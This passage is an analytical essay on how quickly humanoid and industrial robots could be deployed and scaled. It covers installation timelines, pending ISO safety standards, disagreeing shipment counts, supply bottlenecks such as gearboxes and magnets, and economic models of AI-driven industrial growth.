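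One supplier of wheeled humanoids advertises a much faster timeline, with as little as eight to twelve weeks from the first site visit to autonomous operation. This is the supplier's best case, and it offers a fixed list of 19 tasks, so it may do much of the preparation before a customer contacts it.

Sankar puts the supplier's cost of installing a Digit at about $15,000, compared with $150,000 for the robot's parts. This excludes what the customer spends on barriers, network upgrades and its employees' time, which neither Agility nor BMW has published.

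### Safety rules for robots that can fall over

The fourth step is harder for walking robots. Cutting the power is a common way to make an industrial machine safe, but a humanoid without power falls over and may hit the person the shutdown was meant to protect. Digit 5 is designed to move away, stop or sit down when somebody comes too close.

Existing standards don't fully cover balancing robots that move around industrial settings. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explains that ISO 10218, for industrial robots, does not address the risks of moving around. ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings.

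The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. By June 2026, it had reached the committee draft stage, when experts are still reviewing the text. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, describes a three-year timetable that began in July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. On that timetable, the standard would be ready around the middle of 2028, later than Agility plans to put Digit 5 on general sale.

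Even then, it will apply only to workplaces that keep the public out, so it won't cover a NEO in somebody's kitchen. It will also cover only the robot itself. ISO will develop a separate second part on integrating robots into a particular application.

Companies can use humanoids without a shared safety standard. Agility says that Digit passed an independent field evaluation on a customer's production line against US workplace-safety requirements. But without a standard, each supplier has to do more of the work of showing that its robots are safe, and cautious customers may keep robots behind barriers. Barriers take up floor space and rule out jobs where people and robots would work side by side.

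### Which steps better software could shorten

Better software would probably save the most time in training the robot. If a policy could do an unfamiliar job from a spoken instruction, the supplier would not need to record demonstrations at each site. Better software could also reduce changes to the layout, because a robot that can find a part anywhere in a bin doesn't need the part to be in a set position. AI agents could write much of the code that links the robot to other systems. Similarly, Claude saved Anthropic's employees the most time when they connected to a robot dog.

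Other work would take about as long as before. Electricians would have to install charging points, and someone would have to move the racks and fix the wireless coverage. Staff would need training, and the robots' forearms would still break. AI could help write a risk assessment, but the people responsible would still want to see the robot stop safely in their own building. They would also want weeks of normal operation before relying on it, because rare faults take time to appear.

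A more capable robot may need more safety work. A Digit that only moves totes has a short list of hazards. If an update lets it operate machines and pick up tools, the list gets longer, and the owner has to repeat part of the assessment. A separate safety controller, like the one in Digit 5, could limit this extra work if the controller stays the same when the policy changes.

Robots already at work have an advantage here because their owners have paid for the barriers, network and training. An update that makes a robot faster or more reliable at its current job could raise output within days. An update that lets it do a new job at the same workstation might take a few weeks to put into use, mostly because of testing. If the new job is in another part of the building, the owner has to start again from the site survey.

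## How many robots exist and how fast more can be built

A software update would most readily benefit robots already in use. Factories have about five million robots, but nearly all are arms or similar machines with a fixed job. Humanoids, which could in principle move from one job to another, number in the tens of thousands.

### Arms, carts and vacuum cleaners

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and the number in use rose by 9%, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja* gives more exact figures of 603,000 installed and 5.08 million in use. These figures cover reprogrammable machines with at least three axes of movement, from large welding arms to small machines that place parts on circuit boards. The federation has traditionally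 estimated the number in use by adding up past installations and assuming that each robot works for 12 years, rather than by counting running machines.

A 9% rise is a net gain of about 420,000 robots, so roughly 180,000 of the new ones replaced old ones. China installed 354,000, or 59% of all new installations. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is growth of only about 7% a year.

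Suppliers also sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for transporting goods, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which draws on another of the federation's releases. Sales of consumer robots, mostly for household jobs such as vacuuming, reached 34.2 million. These numbers come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry. Home robots are by far the most numerous, but a robot vacuum cleaner has no arms, so no software update will enable it to load a dishwasher.

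### Why the humanoid counts disagree

Estimates of how many humanoids were added worldwide in 2025 differ by almost a factor of three. The federation's figure, about 7,000, is the lowest. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) cites about 13,000 from the research firm Omdia. Another firm, Counterpoint Research, estimates 16,000, according to Gizmochina (2026). The market researcher IDC (2026) puts the number at over 18,000, and *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (Wiley Industry News, 2026) cites over 20,000 from Interact Analysis.

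Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by about a factor of two. The lowest is Smart Analytics Global's figure of 19,100, cited in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports over 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The highest figure, over 40,000 from China, comes from a Chinese industry committee's report described in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

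| Who counted | Period | Humanoids | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | 2025 | About 7,000 | Sales of robots over 140 cm for commercial and professional use |
| Omdia | 2025 | About 13,000 | Shipments |
| Counterpoint Research | 2025 | About 16,000 | Installations |
| IDC | 2025 | Over 18,000 | Shipments |
| Interact Analysis | 2025 | Over 20,000 | Production |
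| Smart Analytics Global | January to June 2026 | 19,100 | Shipments |
| Counterpoint Research | January to June 2026 | Over 22,000 | Shipments, including humanoids on wheels |
| Chinese industry alliance | January to June 2026 | Over 30,000 | Shipments by Chinese companies |
| Chinese industry committee | January to June 2026 | Over 40,000 | Shipments from China |

Much of the gap for 2025 comes from small humanoids, which the federation doesn't count. It also leaves out consumer and military robots. AgiBot, a Shanghai company and the largest maker by most counts, shipped about 5,200 humanoids that year, but CGTN (2026) reports that only 1,300 were full-size.

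Companies also disagree about what counts as a humanoid. The federation requires a human-like appearance and the ability to work autonomously in places designed for people, but not legs, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Unitree, AgiBot's main rival, objects to counting robots on wheels. Unitree says it has built 18,000 two-legged robots in total, which would keep it in first place if wheeled machines didn't count, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). The distinction matters less for physical work than for company rankings, since a wheeled base with two good arms may be more useful in a warehouse than a small robot that can throw punches.

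IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) gives the newest count, with over 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. Counterpoint's full-year forecast of 50,000 looks low, since reaching it would take only 12,000 shipments in the fourth quarter, fewer than in the third. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000, but it counts fewer robots than Counterpoint does, and on its count that total would require more than twice as many robots in the second half as in the first. A total between 50,000 and 60,000 seems most likely on Counterpoint's method. The calculations below use 60,000.

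### What the humanoids are doing

Counterpoint estimates that 33.6% of new humanoids in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment and performances, 27% into research and producing training data, and 19% into guiding or serving visitors. Manufacturing took 12.8% and logistics 4.9%, or about 3,900 robots combined.

Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, puts industrial and commercial uses above 70% of shipments. Both could be right if "commercial" includes robots that people hire to dance at a shopping centre. Interact Analysis is closer to Counterpoint, as it found that only about 10% of the humanoids were in real-world use, mostly in small trials. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that carmakers run pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants".

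Growth in the third quarter came mainly from theme parks, shops and reception desks. UBTECH, a Shenzhen company, increased its market share from 4.4% to 19.8%, helped by a new series of lifelike robots that greet and guide people. AgiBot expects to have around 1,000 robots at one operator's theme parks by the end of the year. Factory and warehouse uses were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and Counterpoint expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

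This makes the existing robots less promising for a software update than the totals suggest. An update can't enable a receptionist robot with decorative hands to pack boxes. Robots that record training data are better candidates because people already use them to handle objects, but their owners would have to stop collecting that data to put them to other work.

### The ceiling on what today's fleet could do

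Suppose that every humanoid made in 2025 and 2026 could do a person's work after an overnight update, and that it then worked around the clock. A day has three eight-hour shifts, so each robot replaces three workers. Taking the highest estimate for 2025:

(20,000 + 60,000) × 3 = 240,000 workers

The International Labour Organization estimates that around 3.6 billion people are in work. The whole fleet would add about 0.007% to that workforce, or one worker for every 15,000. Counting weekends, when most people rest, would raise the multiplier from 3 to 4.2 and the gain to about 0.01%. If the true number of robots were a hundred times higher, the gain would still be below 1%.

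The assumptions are also far too generous. Many of these robots are small, and the Unitree G1 can't work 24 hours a day because it has to rest its motors.

The same calculation for industrial robots gives 5.08 million × 3, or about 15 million workers, which is 0.4% of the workforce. This overstates the potential gain even more, because the arms are bolted down and most already have a job that fills much of their time. If one arm in ten had a suitable gripper, cameras and spare time, the gain would be at most 1.5 million workers, or 0.04% of the workforce. The one-in-ten share is invented, since nobody seems to have measured it.

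That is still about six times the ceiling for humanoids. A large software update in 2026 would probably produce more physical output through ordinary factory arms than through humanoids.

To add 1% to the world's workforce, humanoids working three shifts would have to number 12 million. A hundred million would add about 8%.

### AgiBot, Unitree and Figure

*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026) reports that AgiBot had produced a total of 20,000 humanoids by September 2026. By Counterpoint's figures, AgiBot shipped 9,700 in the first half of the year. Its 28.8% share of third-quarter shipments works out to about 4,600, slightly below its average for the previous two quarters. One flat quarter may mean nothing, but total shipments across all companies grew that quarter because another company, UBTECH, had a new product.

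Unitree shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and about 4,200 in the third quarter. Its target for the year was 10,000 to 20,000, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長*, so it had passed the low end by the end of September. UBTECH plans to build and deliver more than 10,000 industrial humanoids over 2026 and 2027 combined.

American companies ship far fewer humanoids than Chinese ones. Chinese companies accounted for more than 97% of the 19,100 humanoids that Smart Analytics Global counted, which leaves fewer than 600 for the rest of the world. Figure said in March 2025 that its new factory, BotQ, could build up to 12,000 humanoids a year. If the count is about right, Figure shipped at less than a tenth of that rate in early 2026. It may have built more than it shipped, since it trains its own policies and has good reason to keep some robots for that work.

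### Tesla's Optimus line

Tesla announced on 21 October 2026 that it had started making Optimus robots on its high-volume lines in Fremont, California. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the company lists Fremont as in "initial ramp" and a second plant in Texas as under construction. Tesla has not said how many robots it has made or what they will cost. The first robots will collect training data inside the company.

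Elon Musk wants Tesla to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That is about a million a year. One week's output would equal the number of humanoids Interact Analysis counted worldwide for all of 2025. Tesla would also be making more than half as many robots as the cars it delivered in the third quarter, about 37,000 a week.

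Musk told investors that most of the equipment for the million-a-year line is in place, but that Tesla still has to sort out around 10,000 parts and production details, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), a Russian report on the call. The hands are still an unsolved problem. Musk expects to finish fixing the robot's design, reliability and working life by the end of 2027, and to sell to outside customers after that. He hopes production will reach full speed at about the time the robot becomes good enough to sell, which leaves no slack if either is late.

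Tesla fell well short of Musk's earlier target for Optimus. In March 2025, he told staff that he hoped to build about 5,000 of the robots that year. Counterpoint estimated that Tesla accounted for around 5% of the 16,000 humanoids installed in 2025, or about 800.

Musk's record with cars is better. In 2017 he promised that Tesla would be making 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of the year, and it reached that rate six months late, at the end of June 2018. The remaining problem then was to run a factory faster. He has been off by far more when the technology itself was unfinished. In 2019 he predicted a million robotaxis by the following year, and Tesla had about 1,000 in 2026. Optimus needs both a faster factory and a hand that works, so Tesla looks very unlikely to be making 20,000 a week by the end of 2027.

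### The parts that limit supply

The main difficulty in building more humanoids is the precise moving parts, of which a humanoid has many more than other machines. Raw materials are less of a problem. UBTECH's newest industrial humanoid weighs 59.3 kg and a car weighs about 1.5 tonnes, so even 131 million such robots would weigh only about 6% as much as the roughly 90 million vehicles the car industry makes in a year.

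A Tesla line running at its full speed of 20,000 robots a week would need about 30 million motorised joints a year if each robot had 29, like the Unitree G1. That is roughly eight times the 3.6 million joints needed for all the industrial robots installed in 2025, at about six joints each. According to Infobae, Tesla says Optimus is its hardest product to scale because there is no existing supply chain for it.

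A joint usually contains a motor, a gearbox that trades speed for force, bearings and sensors. Many arms use strain-wave gearboxes, in which a thin steel cup flexes as it turns, and few companies make these well. Some humanoids also use planetary roller screws to turn a motor's rotation into a strong straight push, for example in the leg. Grinding the screws' threads precisely enough is slow and requires specialised machines. Designers can avoid some of these parts by using quasi-direct-drive motors, which need only a simple gearbox but must be larger to produce the same force.

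The motors need powerful magnets, and most of those come from China. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Two of these rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength when hot. A manufacturer that does without them has to use bigger motors or keep its motors cooler, and humanoid motors already overheat. Eighteen months later, Musk still listed the limits on Chinese magnets among Tesla's unsolved problems.

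Hands are the least standardised part. UBTECH's new humanoid has 51 joints, many of them in its hands, and each finger joint adds a small motor and another part that can break. UBTECH lets owners swap arms and hands quickly, which it says cuts repair time by 76%.

Tesla should be able to supply a million robot computers a year, since it already puts a computer in each of its cars, though data centres compete for the same chips and memory. Chinese makers may depend more on foreign suppliers for computers than for other parts. UBTECH says that over 93% of its supply chain is Chinese, but the computing power it advertises, 2,070 trillion operations a second, matches Nvidia's figure for its Jetson Thor. If UBTECH's robot uses that chip, American export controls could halt its production, just as Chinese controls could halt production of Optimus.

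Trade restrictions could also limit which robots get an update. China accounted for more than 80% of humanoid installations in 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026), while several of the strongest general AI models belong to American companies. A breakthrough in an American laboratory might not reach most of the world's humanoids through official channels.

### If shipments tripled every year

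Counterpoint's forecast for 2026 is about three times its count for 2025. If shipments start at 60,000 in 2026 and multiply by g every year, the total after n years is

60,000 × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

With g = 3, it grows like this:

| Year | Shipments | Total since the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 2027 | 180,000 | 240,000 |
| 2028 | 540,000 | 780,000 |
| 2029 | 1.6 million | 2.4 million |
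| 2030 | 4.9 million | 7.3 million |
| 2031 | 14.6 million | 21.8 million |
| 2032 | 43.7 million | 65.6 million |
| 2033 | 131 million | 197 million |

The total passes 100 million in the spring of 2033. Robots wearing out would hardly slow this growth. If every robot lasted only three years, those made before 2031 would be gone by the end of 2033, but they make up less than 4% of the total.

By then, robot makers would be selling more humanoids a year than carmakers sell cars. AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $31,000 per robot shipped. At that price, 131 million robots would cost customers $4 trillion in one year. Prices would surely fall, and 聯合新聞網 cites a Chinese consultancy that expects a price war as early as 2027. But nobody will buy on this scale unless the robots do far more useful work than they do now.

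Professional forecasters expect much slower growth than a tripling every year, which would bring shipments to 4.9 million in 2030. Smart Analytics Global predicts half a million shipments that year, IDC 510,000 and Bank of America 1.2 million. None of these forecasts appears to assume a sudden leap in software.

Large industries have rarely grown anywhere near this fast for long. Ford made about 10,700 Model Ts in 1909 and about 500,000 in 1916, so its output grew by a factor of 1.7 each year. According to the International Energy Agency, sales of electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, rose from 113,000 in 2012 to about 17 million in 2024, a factor of 1.5 each year. At these rates, humanoids starting at 60,000 would take much longer to pass 100 million.

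| Yearly multiple | Where it comes from | Total passes 100 million in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Humanoids in 2026 | 2033 |
| 1.9 | Bank of America's forecast, 2026 to 2030 | 2037 |
| 1.75 | US aircraft, 1939 to 1944 | 2038 |
| 1.7 | Smart Analytics Global's forecast, 2026 to 2030 | 2039 |
| 1.5 | Electric cars, 2012 to 2024 | 2042 |

Yearly output of humanoids could plausibly triple for another year or two, because 180,000 or even 540,000 is small compared with what electronics and car factories already make. Tripling seven years in a row would multiply yearly output by more than 2,000. No industry that makes complex machines seems to have done that from a base of tens of thousands.

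### Bombers, the Model 3 and Optimus

People who expect faster growth often point to the Second World War, when American carmakers switched to making weapons. The best-known case is Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan, which built B-24 bombers. Ford brought its managers, engineers and methods, but it built a new factory because bombers were too large and too different from cars to make on its car lines.

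| Project | What was already in place | Time to first output | From first output to volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-24 at Willow Run | A bomber that another company was already building; Ford's staff and suppliers | About 17 months from the start of construction | About a year and a half, to over 400 a month |
| Model 3 at Fremont | A working car plant, established suppliers, experience with two similar cars | About 16 months from the car's unveiling | About a year, to 5,000 a week |
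| Optimus at Fremont | A factory building, experience with motors and batteries, no humanoid supply chain | Under six months from the last car on the old line | Musk's target is about 14 months, to 20,000 a week |

Tesla converted the site quickly. The last Model S and Model X left the line in early May 2026, and Tesla removed the equipment in 46 days. Clearing a hall and installing machines can evidently take only months. In the other two cases, though, making the first unit was easier than increasing production. Tesla built only 260 Model 3s in the first quarter of production because of trouble with automated lines. At Willow Run, the military kept changing the bomber's design, so Ford had to rework expensive tooling made for long runs of identical parts.

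Optimus could have the same problem, since Tesla says it will keep adjusting the hardware as production grows, whereas Ford had a proven aircraft to copy. A new kind of hand could require new motors, new suppliers and a new section of the production line.

The war also shows how fast production can grow when demand doesn't limit it, which might be the case if an update suddenly made humanoids worth far more than they cost. The US government bought nearly every military aircraft industry could deliver, stopped civilian car production in early 1942 and paid for many of the new plants. American aircraft output rose from under 6,000 in 1939 to about 96,000 in 1944. Counting aircraft understates the effort, because they also got much heavier. If humanoid production grew at the same pace from 60,000 in 2026, it would reach about a million a year in 2031.

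## Economic models of automated production

All the industries in those comparisons depended on human engineers, managers and factory workers. Economists can model how output would change if AI did the thinking and robots did the manual work. Output could grow because AI got more out of existing workers and machines, or because robots built more robots and factories.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, treat these as the first two stages of an industrial explosion. In a third stage, microscopic machines would build things faster than large machines can. They call the paper a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods.

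They expect an industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion and to grow more slowly at first. A company that trains a powerful AI model can run millions of copies straight away, but a company that develops a perfect humanoid would need years to build millions of them.

### AI-directed human labour

In the first stage, workers would carry phones or other sensors so that an AI could watch and advise them as they worked. The AI would also coordinate large projects and use the recordings to improve how whole factories run. This stage needs no new robots, so in principle it could spread almost as fast as software. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold.

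| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Top firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | People whose office jobs AI has taken over switch to manual work |

The factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to about 10. All three look too high.

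The first factor compares the average worker with one who is three standard deviations better. Only about one worker in 740 is that good. AI could show people how an exceptional colleague does the job, but it couldn't give them that colleague's strength or years of practice. Raising the average by one standard deviation, already a large improvement, would give a factor of 1.2 to 1.3. On a car assembly line, even that gain wouldn't increase output unless the whole line sped up.

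The second factor compares the average firm with roughly the best one in 44. Davidson and Hadshar avoided a more extreme comparison because AI can't quickly replace poor equipment. But the gap they use probably still includes some differences in equipment, location and the prices customers will pay. Top firms may also employ better workers, in which case multiplying the first two factors counts part of the same gain twice.

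There are enough people for the third factor, at least in manufacturing. NIST, the US standards and measurement agency, reports that 15.2 million Americans worked in manufacturing in 2022, or 9.6% of all employees. Doubling that number would take about 11% of the employees in other sectors. However, the new workers would need training and machines to work with. Without new machines, most would have to work evening, night and weekend shifts.

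Extra shifts can raise output by only a limited amount. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays on automated growth, uses survey data on American plants' operating hours. His growth rates, from the input-output model described below, imply that running existing plants around the clock could raise output to at most about 1.4 times its current level with normal maintenance stops, or at most 2.3 times with no stops.

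For factory output to rise tenfold, each machine would therefore have to produce more than four times as much per hour. AI could reduce idle time and faulty parts, but it couldn't make a furnace melt steel four times as fast. Work that depends less on machines, such as painting houses, may have more room for improvement.

More cautious factors of 1.3 for workers, 1.5 for firms and 1.4 for extra shifts would multiply to about 2.7. These factors are guesses, but a gain of that size would still be far larger than anything today's humanoids could add. It would happen only once, because after people and machines were working as well as they could, further growth would require more machines.

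### Two ways to estimate the robot doubling time

The robot doubling time is the time needed to double the number of robots and other machines that do physical work. At last year's growth of 9%, the number of industrial robots would double in about eight years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that if AI could do all the thinking, the doubling time might be about a year with today's physical technology.

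Their first method asks how long factories would take to produce as much physical capital (buildings, machines and other equipment) as they contain:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year

Value added is the value of what a factory makes, minus what it buys from other firms. If a $1 billion factory adds $1 billion of value a year, it could in principle pay for a copy of itself in one year. If it adds half as much, it would need two years. (The summary table in their appendix has this fraction upside down, but the calculation itself is correct.)

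Davidson and Hadshar give American manufacturing's 2022 value added as $2.6 billion and its capital as $5.4 billion, but both figures should be in trillions. Manufacturing's value added that year was $2.6845 trillion, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025), which uses data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The bureau's total for all private business buildings and equipment was $33.7 trillion (*Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*, 2025). Manufacturing capital of $5.4 trillion would be a plausible 16% of that total, while $5.4 billion would be less than 0.02%.

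Both numbers are too small by the same factor, so the mistake doesn't affect their ratio, which is still about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then argue that running factories day and night would more than make up for the cost of labour, and that better management by AI could cut the time by a further factor of two to four, to a year or less.

The simple ratio leaves out two things. First, some new capital only replaces what has worn out. If factory capital loses 9% of its value a year, a rough average for buildings and equipment, replacement takes about $0.5 trillion and leaves $2.2 trillion for growth. Second, new machines can help to build the next ones, so the growth compounds. The doubling time is then

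ln 2 × 5.4 / 2.2 = 1.7 years

If factories ran around the clock and produced 1.4 times as much, the estimated time would fall to about 1.1 years. Davidson and Hadshar's figure of about a year is therefore fairly plausible, even without a large gain from better management. But the method assumes that all of manufacturing can make capital goods, and a cereal factory can't switch to making machine tools. It also leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on.

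The second method compares a robot's cost with the value of its work:

doubling time = cost of a robot / value of its work per year

An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. A robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

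They then raise this estimate to between one and two years, because rapid growth would require new factories, and building a factory in weeks would be extremely expensive. They suggest that free AI engineering might halve the cost of making robots, which brings the estimate back to about a year. They put less weight on this method than on the first.

The five-month figure depends heavily on how well the robot works. If a robot worked 600 hours a month, as Digit 5 might, but at half a person's speed, it would do about $72,000 worth of work a year at the same wage. It would take 17 months to pay for itself, without allowing for new factories. The calculation also uses today's wages, which could fall if robots became plentiful. The calculation is good evidence that investors would want to buy capable robots, but weaker evidence of how fast an economy could build them.

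Davidson and Hadshar conclude in their main text that the doubling time is on the order of a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years". For comparison, they note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years at times of high demand.

They also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. In other industries, costs typically halve after production has doubled one to five times. Suppose robot costs halve after three doublings, and those doublings take a year each. At half the cost, the next three would take six months each, so the number of robots would grow 64-fold in four and a half years instead of six. There is little good data on how fast robot costs fall, so the speed-up is much less certain than the starting growth rate.

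### How an economy can copy itself

A robot factory needs steel, the steelworks needs electricity, and the power station needs machinery. Binder accounts for this whole chain with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 forecast of America's steel needs in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

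A hypothetical economy with two industries shows how the method produces a growth rate. It has 100 identical machines, which can make either steel or more machines. Each machine in the steelworks makes three tonnes of steel a year, and each machine in the machine factory uses two tonnes of steel a year to build one new machine. Ten machines wear out every year. Robots do all the labour, and nobody consumes anything.

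| Machines building machines | Machines making steel | Steel (tonnes) | New machines | Increase after wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 40 |
| 60 | 40 | 120 | 60 | 50 |
| 70 | 30 | 90 | 45 | 35 |

Some steel goes unused if too many machines are in the steelworks, and the machine factory runs out of steel if too few are. The best split is 60 to 40, which turns 100 machines into 150 in a year. If the economy keeps that split, it grows by 50% a year, the fastest rate it can sustain, and doubles about every 1.7 years.

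If people took half of the 60 new machines for their own use, the number of machines would grow by only 20% a year and take 3.8 years to double. Today's economy grows slowly partly because people consume most of what it produces, and partly because a company gains little from building a second factory if it has nobody to work there.

With many industries, the same calculation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

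Here x is a list of every industry's output, and A, D and B are tables with one row and one column per industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as the steel that goes into machines. Dx is the output that replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. The maximum growth rate is the highest g at which every industry can still get what it needs, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

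### Doubling in about a year

Binder applied this to American data for 2017 covering about 400 industries. He assumed that robots and computers replace every worker but that production methods stay the same. The table shows how the doubling time lengthens as each row adds another cost to those above it.

| What the model includes | Today's operating hours | Around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
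| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The delays average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The last row assumes that people consume enough to roughly halve the growth rate. Without that consumption, the economy would double in well under two years.

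The cost of robots has little effect on these results. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly all the time at a person's speed. Digit's parts cost $150,000, and a robot at that price working at half that speed would cost ten times as much for the same work. Even if both robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the doubling time with plants running around the clock would rise only from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Making robots takes up 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy, while construction takes up 19.5%. Machinery takes up 17.1%, compared with 1.1% in America today.

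Results are similar for other rich countries. In a less detailed version of the model with free labour, Germany's economy would double in 1.8 years and France's in 1.0. Binder couldn't find reliable data for China, but expects it to grow somewhat faster.

He measures physical output rather than GDP because an industrial explosion would completely change prices. The economist Phil Trammell makes the related argument in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* podcast that real GDP "is not a quantity".

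### Starting from today's economy

The American economy can't start growing at its maximum rate at once, because it makes too few of the things that make other things. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how long the change would take. He starts with a simplified case in which investors put a share s of today's output into a separate, fully automated industry every year. That industry reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If it takes v dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, the automated industry matches today's whole economy after

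t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s) years

This takes about five years with an investment of 13% of GDP, about what America now invests in physical capital, and about twelve years with only 0.1%. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 less than triples the time because most of the later investment comes from the automated industry itself.

Binder then models 71 industries in more detail and uses energy production to represent the size of the economy. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Energy is slower because it is already a large industry and power stations require a lot of capital. Even if plants ran around the clock and all spare output went into growth, energy production couldn't double within two years. With a half-year construction delay and half of GDP going into investment, it doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3 years.

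For comparison, figures in the National Association of Manufacturers' *Facts About Manufacturing* show that American manufacturing grew by 0.9% after inflation in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would double in about 20 years.

If plants run around the clock, the model projects more than 20 million robots around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. These figures are far above the forecasts of 0.5 to 1.2 million shipments in 2030, but Binder counts years from the arrival of full automation, whenever that happens.

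Binder's model also assumes a single planner who knows in advance where every machine should go and acts without delay. Real investors would have to guess which factories to build, and some would guess wrong. They would also have to invest far more in industry than they do now. American spending on factory buildings fell from $235 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026). The decline shows that the boom Binder describes has not begun, but it isn't evidence against his model, because the AI he has in mind doesn't exist yet.

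### The last tasks and the scarcest parts

All these results assume that machines do every job needed to produce more machines. Binder argues that a few exceptions would not matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. By then, he expects, AI would probably have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks.

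The arithmetic is right, but possible growth shrinks quickly as the share of human work rises. If people had to do a fifth of the work, output could grow only fivefold, and if they had to do half, it could only double. It also takes time to retrain a driver to assemble wiring harnesses, and the driver may not live near the factory. With today's robot bodies, people would have to keep doing much more than a twentieth of the manual work. Binder's answer therefore depends on the new, specialised machines that he expects an automated economy to build.

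If the last task left to automate were one in 20, there would be plenty of time to automate it, because output would take about 12 years to grow 20-fold, assuming that every doubling after the first took 2.3 years.

A shortage of parts could limit automated production more than a shortage of workers. A reader commenting on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chips could plausibly be the main bottleneck, because chip-making is very complex and has long lead times, but still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that expanding the chip industry could make up for the long lead times. He acknowledged, however, that he hadn't looked into this in detail and that a broad industry category might hide such a bottleneck.

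The same problem applies to the strain-wave gearboxes and roller screws in humanoid joints, which a table with 400 industries puts into much broader categories. In the model, a little more general machinery can therefore make up for a shortage of one part. In practice, if the supply of an essential part could double only every three years, the economy could not double any faster until engineers designed around the part. They often can, for example by using motors that need only a simple gearbox, but the redesign takes time.

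Binder expects oil to be the only natural resource to run short, after the economy has grown severalfold. At today's costs, switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to closer to two years than one.

Some of his other assumptions make growth too slow. He holds technology fixed at the American methods of 2017, which suit human workers. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster growth could be if factories left out everything that is there only for people and average producers caught up with the best.

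*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three reasons AI could speed up growth about tenfold: the AI workforce could keep growing along with the economy, it could grow very fast, and rapid automation could bring a large one-time rise in output. Erdil and Besiroglu weigh these against nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. Binder's model deals mainly with the bottlenecks. A reader who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

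### Why adoption might take decades

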